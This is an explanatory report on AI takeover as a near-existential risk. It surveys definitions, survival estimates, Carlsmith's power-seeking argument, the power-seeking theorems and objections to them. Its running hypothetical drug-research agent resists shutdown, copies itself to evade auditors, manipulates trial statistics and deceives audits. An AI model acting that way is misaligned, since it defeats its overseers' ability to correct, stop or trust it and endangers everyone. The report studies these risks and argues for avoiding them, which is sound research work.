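# Machine takeover as a near-existential risk, and why developers of advanced AI should avoid it

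## What is a machine takeover, and why call it near-existential?

A machine takeover, or AI takeover, is an event or process in which artificial intelligence systems gain control over the decisions that shape humanity's future, and humans cannot take that control back at will. The novelist Samuel Butler hinted in 1863 that machines might come to dominate people, and the mathematicians Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener gave warnings in 1950 and 1960. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) briefly traces this history. AI companies and governments now discuss the subject too, and the European Union has included "loss of control" in its code of practice for AI developers.

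In this report, advanced AI means AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at most intellectual work and can act on its own over long tasks. Definitions vary, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) instead uses the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) for AI that outperforms at least 90% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. Most classic takeover stories feature a superintelligence, but Kasirzadeh notes that some researchers think a narrower system with a few extremely powerful abilities could be dangerous enough.

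An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out its own steps. A chatbot asked why a program crashes gives an answer, while an agent can read the code, try a repair, run the tests and try again, perhaps for hours, without anyone approving each step. An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals its developers or users did not intend, which does not require malice. For example, a system is slightly misaligned if it has learned to make work look finished when its developers wanted the work to be finished.

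### Losing control, and losing it for good

Loss of control is the condition in which humans can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. It may or may not lead to a takeover, and official definitions differ on this point. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) cites two of them. The EU's code defines it as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which would include a brief failure at one data centre. The definition in the International AI Safety Report, an assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is much closer to a takeover, because it covers only AI systems that operate outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control".

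Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, proposed a scale for how severe a loss of control over AI is. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how public information might reveal a loss of control, describes its three bands. "Deviation" is harm below the level of a national emergency. "Bounded" loss of control does severe damage that people can contain, though with difficulty. "Strict" loss of control is maximally severe and permanent. An AI agent that ignores a stop command and deletes a company's files would therefore be a deviation, while a takeover nobody can undo would be a strict loss of control.

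*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines a people as in control if it can decide what it wants and then bring it about. This definition suits the idea of takeover because it describes something humans could lose. Nobody today controls the world economy the way a driver controls a car, so it would be odd to say that machines could take that kind of control away. After a takeover, humans might still farm, vote and run shops, but when their goals conflicted with the machines' goals on anything important, the machines would get their way.

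A takeover by machines also differs from misuse of AI by people. MacAskill and Moorhouse list "human takeover", by whoever controls superintelligence, as a separate danger. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, counts an event as a takeover only if AIs go egregiously against their developer's intentions, no other human group controls them, and they end up with effectively all power. Rule by a dictator with an obedient army of AI systems is therefore not a machine takeover, however terrible it is. Misuse might still turn into a takeover, for example if a terrorist group releases an AI agent built to spread itself and then finds that it cannot call the agent back. The classification depends on who holds power at the end, because a human ruler can die, relent or lose a civil war, and a machine that nobody can switch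 off requires different remedies.

### Extinction is only one way to lose the future

The standard definition of existential risk comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) defines it as a risk that intelligent life from Earth will die out prematurely, or will survive but suffer the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its potential for desirable development. The second possibility matters most for takeover. Bostrom describes four classes of existential risk, and in three of them humanity survives, at least at first. It may permanently stagnate below the technological level it could have reached, reach that level in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed", or reach it in good order and later come to ruin. One of Bostrom's examples of a flawed outcome is a world in which machines without consciousness have replaced biological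 minds, so nobody can enjoy the wealth and capability that exist there.

In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) shortens the definition to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He distinguishes three outcomes that humanity could be locked into: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, and an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation survives but in a terrible form with little or no value. A bad enough machine takeover would be a dystopia of this kind even if it killed no one. Ord does not count a new dark age as an existential catastrophe, however dreadful it is, if humanity can recover from it.

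The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives two sorts of reason for not equating existential catastrophe with extinction. Extinction is too narrow, because a permanent worldwide tyranny could be about as bad. Extinction also need not be a disaster from an impartial point of view if *Homo sapiens* slowly evolved into another species, or gave way to successors, even artificial ones, who were just as intelligent and sentient. This leaves open the possibility of a takeover that turns out well, such as rule by a benevolent machine. "Takeover" describes who decides, so calling one an existential catastrophe adds a judgement about how much value the future has lost.

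"Near-existential" has no settled technical meaning. The closest established term is probably "global catastrophe", which the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Existential catastrophe* applies to a worldwide collapse that can be reversed, but that term also covers much smaller disasters. A workable definition of near-existential risk is a risk of harm to all humanity that comes close to an existential catastrophe but falls short of extinction or may be reversible.

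Greaves already counts any event nearly as bad as extinction as existential, so "near-existential" must mean that something keeps an event out of even that broad category. For a takeover, that is usually a real chance of recovery.

### A ladder of outcomes

The outcomes of an attempted takeover can be arranged by how much of humanity comes through.

| Outcome | What happens | Existential or near-existential? |
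|---|---|---|
| Failed or reversed attempt | AI systems seize some or nearly all power, and people win it back | Near-existential if the harm reaches all humanity; otherwise a lesser disaster |
| Lasting rule over a surviving humanity | Most people live, but machines make the decisions that matter | Existential if the rule is permanent and ruins most of humanity's potential; near-existential while people have a real chance of recovery |
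| Mass death | A large share of humanity dies during the takeover or after it | Existential if the survivors never recover; near-existential if they do |
| Extinction | No humans remain | Existential |

Whether a disaster counts as existential depends more on whether it is permanent than on how many people it kills. Bostrom quotes a thought experiment in which Derek Parfit compares peace, a war that kills 99% of people, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the second and third was very much greater than the difference between the first and second, though most people think the reverse. His reason was that the survivors of a 99% war could rebuild, and perhaps a billion years of history could still follow. By the same logic, a bloodless takeover that never ends could be worse than a murderous one that humanity defeats. Many people give the lives of those now living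 far more weight than Parfit's comparison does, but one can reject his conclusion and still see that "existential" refers to permanence. Bostrom's earlier *Existential Risks* (2002) makes the same distinction between "endurable" disasters, which people can recover from or cope with, and "terminal" ones.

Greaves describes a worldwide dictatorship that will almost certainly last until humanity dies out but has a 1% chance of being overthrown. It would be strange to deny that this is an existential catastrophe just because it might not be permanent. Greaves favours measuring the loss in expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probability. An event is then an existential catastrophe if it removes more than some large fraction, α, of the expected value of humanity's future. Greaves suggests 90% for α and allows that 50% would also be reasonable.

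A simplified case shows where this puts the boundary. Let *V* be the value of humanity's future compared with immediate extinction, and let *r* be the chance that people one day throw off machine rule. Suppose that recovery restores everything and that a future under the machines is worth no more than extinction. The expected loss is then (1 − *r*)*V*. With α at 90%, a takeover is existential if the chance of recovery is below 10%; with α at 50%, it is existential if the chance is below one half. Greaves's dictatorship, with its 1% chance of being overthrown, counts as existential on either figure. Takeovers with better odds of recovery fall into near-existential territory, and so do ones in which life under the machines keeps a good part of its value. (The exact cut-off is arbitrary, as Greaves freely admits.)

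People living through a takeover might not know whether it was reversible. In another of Greaves's cases, advanced AI has secretly made a dictatorship unbreakable. A resistance forms, and everyone outside the inner circle rationally keeps hoping for a victory that cannot come. The rulers in this example are human, but it would work just as well with machines in their place. Nobody can say today whether a given takeover would be reversible, which is a good reason to use the label "near-existential" when discussing takeover in advance. The label should not be reassuring, because possible takeovers include existential catastrophes.

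### Would anyone survive?

Even people who take the danger seriously disagree about how much of the probability belongs on that top rung. Nate Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superintelligence. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, he argues that a superintelligence truly indifferent to humans would kill them anyway. It could use the energy in living things. If it enclosed or dismantled the sun to collect its power, Earth would freeze as a side effect. Humans who had built one superintelligence might also build a second, which would be a serious rival, so killing them would be prudent. Soares compares people to horses, whose numbers collapsed once cars arrived and which remain mostly because some humans like having them around.

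In a comment beneath the essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano guesses that killing everyone would gain an AI something like a billionth to a trillionth of the resources available to it. Keeping the planet habitable might slow its expansion by a month or so. When an AI would give up so little by sparing people, even a faint preference for their survival is enough for it to spare them. Humans spend more than a trillionth of their income (about $100 a year for the whole species) on all sorts of things they barely care about. Christiano puts the chance that a takeover involves billions of deaths closer to 50% than 99%.

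Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, disputes the argument that a superintelligence would spare people because doing so would take so little of its resources. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, he calculates that the light falling on Earth is about the same share of the sun's output as $77 is of the fortune of the billionaire Bernard Arnault, then put at $170 billion, and Arnault does not give $77 to whoever asks. Yudkowsky also thinks trade would not save people. The economic law of comparative advantage shows that a weaker producer and a stronger one can both gain from exchange, but not that the weaker one's labour is worth more to the stronger than the land and sunlight it lives on.

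Christiano claimed that because sparing humans would take few resources, even slight concern for them would be enough. This reply is sound only against the stronger view that an AI would spare humans without any such concern. So the disagreement is about whether a misaligned AI would have any concern for humans, and of what sort. Christiano finds it hard to think of a plausible account of machine psychology that rules it out, given how messily preferences form. Soares thinks that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit, and to keep caring as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares add that a little concern could go wrong in many ways. An AI that likes having humans around might prefer an altered version of them,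 much as a kind-hearted human might remove parasites from nature. It might also hold people to the values of the 2020s for ever. Humans would survive in some form, but several of these outcomes would still be existential catastrophes on Ord's definition.

Greenblatt estimates that, if AIs took over, about half of the people then alive would die in expectation, and that the chance of extinction would be about 25%. He attributes 15 of those 25 percentage points to industrial expansion, in which machines boil the oceans or strip the biosphere because nothing stops them. He thinks there is about an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough because of haste, rivalry among AIs or neglect. Active hostility to humans adds around 4 points to the extinction risk, and killing to win or keep power adds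 about 5 more.

Greenblatt calls these notes low-effort and very speculative, so the percentages are only rough, but they show which assumption matters most to the result. One reader who replied to the notes accepted the structure of the calculation but put the chance that AIs would care even a little about humans at no more than 10 to 15%, instead of 85%. With that change, the chance that AIs care a little and that this is enough to prevent extinction drops from about 70% to about 10%, and extinction becomes the normal result of a takeover. No experiment has yet settled which figure is closer to the truth.

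Greenblatt and Christiano agree that weaker AI systems may kill more people while taking over than stronger ones would. A vastly superior machine can safely leave its opponents alive. One that is barely strong enough may need threats or a pandemic to get its way, and several AI systems fighting each other might seize whatever humans depend on in order to gain a few days' lead. Christiano considers this kind of conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. A failed attempt could therefore kill a great many people, even if humanity won in the end.

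### All at once, or bit by bit

Nearly all the accounts above describe a takeover as a seizure of power that happens at a particular time. Kasirzadeh calls the general form of this view the decisive hypothesis, which holds that existential risk from AI consists in abrupt, large-scale events that wipe out humanity or damage its potential beyond recovery. Ord is representative in writing that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history".

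Kasirzadeh contrasts this with an accumulative hypothesis, in which harm builds up through many less severe disruptions. People usually class these as social or ethical risks, and they include misinformation, loss of privacy, malicious use, and economic and political instability. The disruptions interact and weaken society's ability to absorb shocks, until some further stress causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this process to climate change, where no single emission does much.

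This differs from a gradual handover of power to machines. Kasirzadeh's accumulative path ends in collapse, whether or not machines are ruling anything by then, while a gradual handover could end in an orderly and even prosperous world that humans no longer control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) offers more exact terms for the contrast. In active loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that get round or oppose human oversight. In passive loss of control, people delegate important decisions to AI because they trust it or because their competitors are doing so. For example, a bank might let an AI system approve its loans because every other bank does, then a ministry might draft its budgets the same way, and then a court might follow. Each step looks reversible, but after thirty years, perhaps nobody is left who knows how to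 do the work, and the overall change can't be undone. *Signals in the Noise* describes a 2025 argument of this type, that ordinary improvements in AI could end in human disempowerment without any coordinated power-seeking by the machines.

Greenblatt would not count such a gradual handover as a takeover, because his definition leaves out power that AIs acquire through payment or trade with humans on terms the AIs largely honour. The broader definition includes it, provided that humans really cannot take the decisions back. The broader definition seems preferable here, because people lose the same thing either way. A gradual handover may even have a decisive moment, the last day on which people could still have reversed it, though they would be unlikely to notice it. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, the Institute for Security and Technology expects loss of control to emerge gradually more often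 than instantly. Most loss of control would fall far short of takeover, however, so this is only weak evidence about how a takeover would happen.

### The argument against taking the chance

People who build advanced AI for good ends, such as curing diseases or ending poverty, should avoid any scenario in which machines take control from humanity, even if they think it unlikely. A takeover could happen without anyone intending it, and it would harm everyone and be an existential catastrophe or close to one. Even a small chance of so large a loss weighs heavily against the benefits of continuing, especially because most of the people who bear the risk never agreed to it and a developer's good intentions don't reduce it. The argument doesn't assume that a takeover would kill everyone, so people can accept it whether or not they side with Christiano against Soares. A critic could still deny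 that machines could take over, hold that the chance is too small to guide action, or argue that the good advanced AI would do, or the harm from delaying it, justifies the risk.

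## How could AI that was built to help people take over?

In the standard account of a machine takeover, well-meaning developers make a useful AI system very capable and let it act on its own. Training leaves the system with goals that differ somewhat from the ones they intended. Whatever those goals are, the system can usually achieve more of them with extra resources, and little or nothing once somebody has switched it off. If it is capable enough, it gains those resources and stays on even when its overseers object. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, turned this account into an argument with six premises and assigned a probability to each.

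The steps are easier to judge in a particular case. Suppose a company builds an AI agent to run its research on new drugs.

### From assistant to director

At first the drug system reads papers and suggests molecules, and the company's chemists decide which ones to make. The suggestions are good, and soon there are far more than the chemists can review, so the company lets the system order materials and run the laboratory robots itself. A year later it is hiring contract laboratories, designing clinical trials and moving money between projects. Each time the company gives the system more control, the decision is sensible, because patients are waiting and a competitor whose system doesn't have to wait for a committee is getting ahead.

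The drug system now has the three properties that Carlsmith thinks make AI dangerous in combination. It has *advanced capability*, meaning that it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as science, engineering, strategy or persuasion. It does *agentic planning*: it makes and carries out plans on the basis of a model of the world. And it has *strategic awareness*, because that model represents fairly accurately what would follow from gaining or losing power over people and things. (Carlsmith calls these "APS systems", for advanced, planning and strategically aware.)

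An AI drug researcher needs strategic awareness to run a clinical trial, because it has to predict how regulators, hospitals and the finance department will behave. A system that can predict all this can also predict who might cancel the programme, and why.

### Goals that nobody quite chose

The company wants medicines that make people healthier at a tolerable cost and risk. Nobody can write a formula for that, so the company trains the system on something it can measure, such as the number of candidate drugs that succeed in trials. Training adjusts the system until its behaviour scores well, but the engineers can't write a goal directly into the system or reliably tell afterwards what goal it has learned.

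This can go wrong when the score is a poor measure of what people want, which researchers call reward mis-specification. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) describes engineers who wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's top. It learned to turn the red brick on end instead. Similarly, the drug system might enrol patients who would have recovered anyway.

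Even when the score measures the right thing, a system can also learn to pursue something that only accompanied a high score in training, which is called goal misgeneralisation. Thorstad gives the example of an agent that learned to open chests with keys and came to value the keys as well. In a place full of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. The drug system might come to value successful trials for their own sake. It would behave exactly as if it cared about patients, as long as every trial concerned a disease that people actually had.

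Thorstad accepts that such errors happen but denies that they are enough to lead to a takeover. A system that slightly overvalued situations in which people drink green tea would be misaligned but not dangerous. The argument requires a system that gives far too little weight to the harm of disempowering humanity, or one that values some other goal so much that achieving enough of it would outweigh that harm. He knows of no example of misgeneralisation that comes close to this, and many of the known examples involve very simple systems.

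This complaint about the evidence is fair, but a catastrophic error may not look large from the outside. If the drug system has learned to value successful trials but not to value leaving people in charge, it has no second value to limit how it pursues the first. Its developers could easily miss this, because a closely supervised system would have no occasion to show it.

### Why so many goals lead to the same means

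Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different final goals give an agent reason to seek the same means. Bostrom's list of such means, following the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, includes staying in existence, keeping one's goals from being changed, thinking better, developing technology and acquiring resources. Each has an obvious use in drug research. More computers would let the system screen more molecules. A three-month shutdown for an audit would cost it three months of trials. If the engineers retrained it to care about something else, there would be fewer successful trials afterwards, which by its present standard is a loss. (*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a philosophy paper by Southan, Ward and Semler, disputes the item about goals: an agent can be fully rational about means, they argue, without any reason to keep its present ends.)

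Not all misbehaviour involves seeking power. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that runs an electrical grid for two towns and, in certain storms, sends electricity to only one of them. People might die, but the system isn't trying to gain anything or to stop anyone from repairing it. If the drug system manipulates its trial statistics, it does harm in the same passive way. But if it copies itself to a contractor's servers so that the auditors can't stop it, it is seeking power, and the people trying to fix the problem now have an opponent. Carlsmith contrasts this with nuclear contamination, which is also hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

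Carlsmith treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that could turn out to be false. Perhaps training will produce systems that plan well but never consider seizing power, much as most people never consider murder when they want something. He calls that "a delicate dance". The drug system would need an accurate picture of the world, including how power would help it, and would have to ignore that knowledge every time it makes a plan.

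### Winning the conflict

Suppose the auditors find the copies and the company orders the system to stop. Whether it can refuse depends on what it can do and what stands in its way. Carlsmith's list of possible means includes breaking into other computers, stealing or earning money, buying computing power, paying or deceiving people, influencing politics, and taking over automated factories. The most extreme means are weapons, including biological ones. The drug system starts with a budget, contractors who take its orders by email, and robots that make molecules to specification. But large-scale manufacturing is hard to hide, some experiments take months however clever the experimenter is, and the company and its government would have their own AI systems. Carlsmith describes the move from seeking power to getting it as "non-trivial" and thinks people may well contain some quite serious attempts.

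Soares, of MIRI, expects far less resistance. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he argues that very good thinking is the scarce ingredient. Living cells can already build proteins to order, and people will do laboratory work for clients they have never met so, in his view, a system that had mastered protein design could have someone make nanomachines that spread unnoticed into every human bloodstream and then kill everyone at once. Carlsmith replied that such scenarios rely mostly on nanotechnology, biotechnology and almost unlimited hacking, and that without them the stories "get harder to tell". A great deal therefore depends on how much an AI could achieve by thought before it had to run slow and visible experiments. Nobody knows, and using such a system in a drug laboratory would be a risky way to find out.

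AI systems could also take over without any one of them being supreme. Carlsmith observes that no single person or institution rules the world, yet chimpanzees have no say in it. If similar AI systems ran the ports, banks and power companies, and most of them pursued goals their owners hadn't intended, people could lose control to them collectively even while the systems kept competing with each other.

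Carlsmith expects some warning before a takeover, but he gives reasons not to rely on it. If engineers penalise a system for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they would detect. A more capable system can also better predict which attempts to seize power would fail, so visible failures may become rarer even if nobody has solved the underlying problem. The drug system might pass every audit for six years. By then it would supply a third of the world's new medicines, several health ministries would depend on it, and the order to stop would come too late.

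### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's argument covers the years up to 2070. Each premise's credence, or degree of belief, assumes that all the earlier premises are true, so multiplying the credences gives the probability that every premise is true.

| Premise | Credence | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
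| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

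The result is about 5%. Premise 2 could fail if collections of narrow, specialised systems work as well as one planner with a broad view of the world. Premise 3 gets only 40% because a system only has to behave safely in the situations it actually meets, and developers can control many of those. On premise 5, Carlsmith notes that a trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far short of the end of human control.

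Carlsmith acknowledged that the numbers were unstable. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood, and using optimistic or pessimistic values for every premise gave results from about 1% to about 40%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), written as he left that grantmaker to help design the character of Anthropic's AI model Claude, he put the probability that the technology would destroy "the entire future of the human species" in double digits. He gave that estimate no 2070 deadline and did not break it down into premises, so it can't be compared exactly with his first.

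In 2021, Carlsmith was unsure whether anyone would be able to build APS systems by 2070 or would have much reason to. Companies now sell agents that plan and act over long tasks. A reader who treats premise 1 as settled and keeps his other 2021 estimates gets an overall probability of 8%. Treating premise 2 as settled too raises it to 10%.

### Does a long chain understate the risk?

Multiplying the probabilities of many premises easily gives a small number. Six premises at 90% each come to 53%, and six at 80% come to 26%. If people are reluctant to go above 80% for anything, an argument will look weaker just because someone has split it into more premises. People also find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true. In a world where AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, much has gone wrong with training, oversight and regulation,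 so the next premise should seem more likely than it does today. Yudkowsky calls this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy.

Carlsmith also accepts that his conclusion could be true even if some of his premises are false. A laboratory might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or release one by accident. A system that falls short of the APS definition might also seize power. Multiplying the probabilities of his premises gives the probability of only one route to catastrophe, and the total risk includes the others. If there were three independent routes, each with a 5% chance of leading to catastrophe, the chance that at least one did would be about 14%. Carlsmith, however, would have added only a percentage point or two for scenarios outside his premises.

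*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* also criticizes Carlsmith for asking what must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, when he could ask what must go right for humanity to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. The drug company may have a safe system this year, but it and its competitors must also make next year's more capable systems safe.

But some events do require many things to happen, and an argument with only two or three premises can hide that. Carlsmith checked his work by compressing the six premises into three (65%, 35% and 20%) and again got about 5%, though he admits he was by then used to thinking in terms of the longer version. Soares gave the same three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which comes to 77%. Rohin Shah, writing in the Alignment Newsletter, put his own numbers into the longer argument and got about 4%. Soares objects to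 the method, but it can't explain the gap between 5% and 77%, because he got the higher figure by multiplying too. He and Carlsmith disagree about how hard it is to align a powerful system and about what happens to people who fail.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Both of those questions depend on how strongly a misaligned system would be drawn to power. Some researchers have tried to settle that mathematically. The best-known attempt is *Optimal policies tend to seek power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and four colleagues. They model the world as a finite set of states. An agent moves from state to state and collects a reward in each, and it counts later rewards for less than earlier ones, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The power of a state *s* is then, roughly, how well an agent can expect to do from there when nobody knows yet what it will be rewarded for:

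Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the most reward an agent can collect starting from *s*, *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, and the average is over the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves only the reward the agent can still influence, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

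Turner and colleagues proved that, for "most" reward functions, a state with more options gives an agent at least as much power as one with fewer, and that actions which keep more options open tend to be the best ones. To define "most", they take a set of rewards, shuffle which state gets which reward, and count how many shufflings favour each action.

Suppose the drug system can accept shutdown or carry on, and that carrying on lets it bring about one of three lasting results, A, B or C. If we give these four outcomes different values at random, shutdown has the highest value in a quarter of the cases. In the other three quarters, a patient system would do best to carry on, even with no fear of death, because three of the four outcomes require it to keep running.

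This is a real result, but it does not establish how any AI that a company might train would behave. Turner and colleagues only conjectured that such agents would also gather resources at the expense of everyone else. Thorstad makes three criticisms of the argument from the theorems to catastrophe.

First, Thorstad thinks they support the wrong claim. They suggest that a system already bent on ruling humanity would resist shutdown, but not that systems would be bent on ruling humanity in the first place, which is what needs to be shown. He points out that an agent may not pursue something that would help with most of its goals, or may pursue it without going to catastrophic lengths. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he has other values.

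For his second criticism, he replaces the model's single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where an agent counts sheep and can never leave. Dreamland has more options than anything else, so by the same theorems most agents should go there. In the example above, if shutdown consists of ten distinguishable ways of doing nothing, then it contains the best outcome in ten cases out of thirteen. Either developers have an easy fix for the danger, or sensible agents would treat all the sheep-counting as one outcome, in which case we can't predict much about what agents will do merely by counting outcomes.

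The third criticism is that real agents don't get their values by shuffling. Someone who could help an old woman across the road could also rob, blackmail or murder her. The harmful options outnumber the kind ones, but that doesn't make a decent person more likely to choose a harmful one. How reassuring this is depends on how good training is at producing decent systems, which the two sides already disagreed about.

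J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, uses the more general tools of decision theory to ask what rational agents would do if their desires were picked at random. He finds that they would be biased towards leaving less to chance, keeping the desires they have, and having more choices later. But these biases don't guarantee any particular behaviour, and a bias towards keeping options open doesn't clearly favour conquest. As Thorstad reports the point, disempowering humans might close options off, since it would leave fewer agents to deal with. The drug system, for example, would lose its chemists, contractors and trial volunteers. *The Veto Variable* (2026) tries to avoid the dispute about random goals by arguing that people's ability to override a system is a disadvantage to it whatever its goal. It still concedes to Gallow that this gives "an incentive, not a prediction", because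 it establishes the direction of the effect but not its size.

Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is the most useful attempt to work out how much truth remains in the idea that AI agents would seek power by default. It describes an agent's position by the set of lotteries open to it, where a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. If one position offers every lottery that another does, plus others, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely than not to choose it. If the added lotteries extend the agent's choices in *every* direction, as extra money, energy or computing power roughly might, the agent is almost certain to choose that position and will accept some risk to get it.

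Most real decisions aren't like that, because each option makes some outcomes possible and rules out others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what an agent with unknown goals will choose. An agent that is happy with nearly any outcome will want the power to prevent the few it hates, while one that is happy with almost none will want the power to bring about the few it likes, so the two may choose differently. Absolute power is the exception because it suits them both, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive.

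So instrumental convergence is most predictive when one system could win outright, as in the case Soares describes, and much less so in a world with many other agents, where grabbing power is risky and closes off other good things. In that world, the drug system might do best by making drugs. Tarsney adds that the exact odds hardly matter for a danger this large, since a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent sought power "would be more than enough to worry about". He doesn't argue that real AI systems will have random or nearly random goals.

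### "Machines have no drive to dominate"

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, has long argued that people who fear a takeover are projecting human nature onto machines. In a 2019 essay, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote that humans evolved the urge to dominate because they are social animals whose ancestors competed for rank, and that intelligence alone does not produce it. Carlsmith cites the psychologist Steven Pinker's similar remark that no law makes intelligent agents "turn into ruthless conquistadors".

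LeCun is probably right about the urge, and the argument doesn't use it. The drug system resists shutdown because a system that isn't running completes no trials. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes the point with a robot that fetches coffee, which it can't do if it's dead. Carlsmith also describes an OpenAI experiment in which AI players of hide-and-seek learned to seize and lock up blocks and ramps, although the only reward was for hiding or for finding. (The world was a very simple one, and nobody had tried to discourage this.)

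The objection is stronger as a claim about degree. Most people want some money and security but don't try to rule the world, partly because they would fail and partly because they wouldn't enjoy it. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, who are otherwise sympathetic to the worry, accept that AI systems might want power, but not enough to destroy humanity, just as a state can seek power without destroying every rival. Carlsmith (2025), in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?*, likewise makes incentives a separate condition. A system must be able to plan and must care about the longer term, but seeking power must also be its best option, which depends on how easy a takeover would be and how well people guard against one. Developers can work on these incentives, but that is less reassuring for a system so capable that the usual deterrents don't apply.

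### "We can always switch it off"

This is reasonable for the AI systems of today and the near future. Computers need electricity, they sit in buildings that somebody owns, and companies can withdraw a product within hours. People have also held back from entire technologies. Carlsmith mentions human cloning, and the retreat from nuclear power in countries like the United States after well-known accidents. A frightening failure by an AI system might lead to recalls, new laws or a ban.

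But a switch helps only if somebody notices the problem in time, can reach every copy and is willing to accept the consequences of switching the system off. The drug system could avoid notice by behaving well for as long as bad behaviour would get it switched off. It could make copies of itself, perhaps so many that nobody could remove them all without, in Carlsmith's example, shutting down the internet. Even without scheming, it could become so useful that turning it off would interrupt the treatment of millions of people. Carlsmith compares this to climate change, which has kept getting worse even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus in the 1980s.

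Thorstad would answer that resistance to shutdown is an engineering problem that engineers might solve. They may, and building systems that accept being switched off is a good plan. But the objection then depends on carrying out that plan, so it's no longer a reason to think that the switch will work by default.

### "It would understand what we meant"

Russell gives a well-known example of a badly specified goal. Somebody asks a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives everyone alive tumours to speed up its trials. Many people find this absurd because they think nothing that clever could be so obtuse. Thorstad put the same task to OpenAI's model GPT-4o, which suggested sensible lines of research. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone, it refused and gave the right moral reasons.

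The traditional reply is that a system can understand what people want without caring about it. The drug system may know that its makers wanted healthy patients and still pursue successful trials, because that is what it learned to pursue. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the more general claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with any final goal. Carlsmith's example is a program built to *lose* at chess. Making it more intelligent would make it better at losing, and wouldn't lead it to conclude that it ought to win. GPT-4o's answer is good evidence that it understood the question, but much weaker evidence about what an agent would do over months of work with real resources.

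Thorstad's case is stronger than this reply allows, however. Developers once had to specify a machine's goal as a crude formula, but they can now explain what they want in ordinary language to a system that has learned from an enormous range of human writing. This rules out some of the ways a goal can go wrong. The orthogonality thesis doesn't contradict Thorstad, because it is only about what is possible. As Carlsmith notes, intelligence and good values might still tend to go together in practice. Whether they do depends on training, so argument alone can't settle the question.

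Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2022) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that the case for existential risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. One is general intelligence, which people have in mind when they predict that AI will surpass humanity and escape its control. This would include the ability to ask whether one's goals are worth having. The other is skill at finding means to a given end, which is what people mean when they say that any goal can go with any intelligence. If superhuman power comes from general intelligence, one can't simply assume that a system which has it will keep pursuing a foolish goal.

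This objection works against some loose versions of the argument. It has less force against Carlsmith, who explicitly uses intelligence to mean being better at things like planning, learning and communicating, and who defines dangerous capability by the tasks a system can do. Strategy, hacking and persuasion would be enough to defeat the drug company, and a system could excel at all three without ever questioning its goal of successful trials. If it did question that goal, it might change its mind, or it might consider the matter carefully and carry on, as many intelligent people have done despite understanding the moral case against their actions.

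## What have AI systems done so far that bears on the risk?

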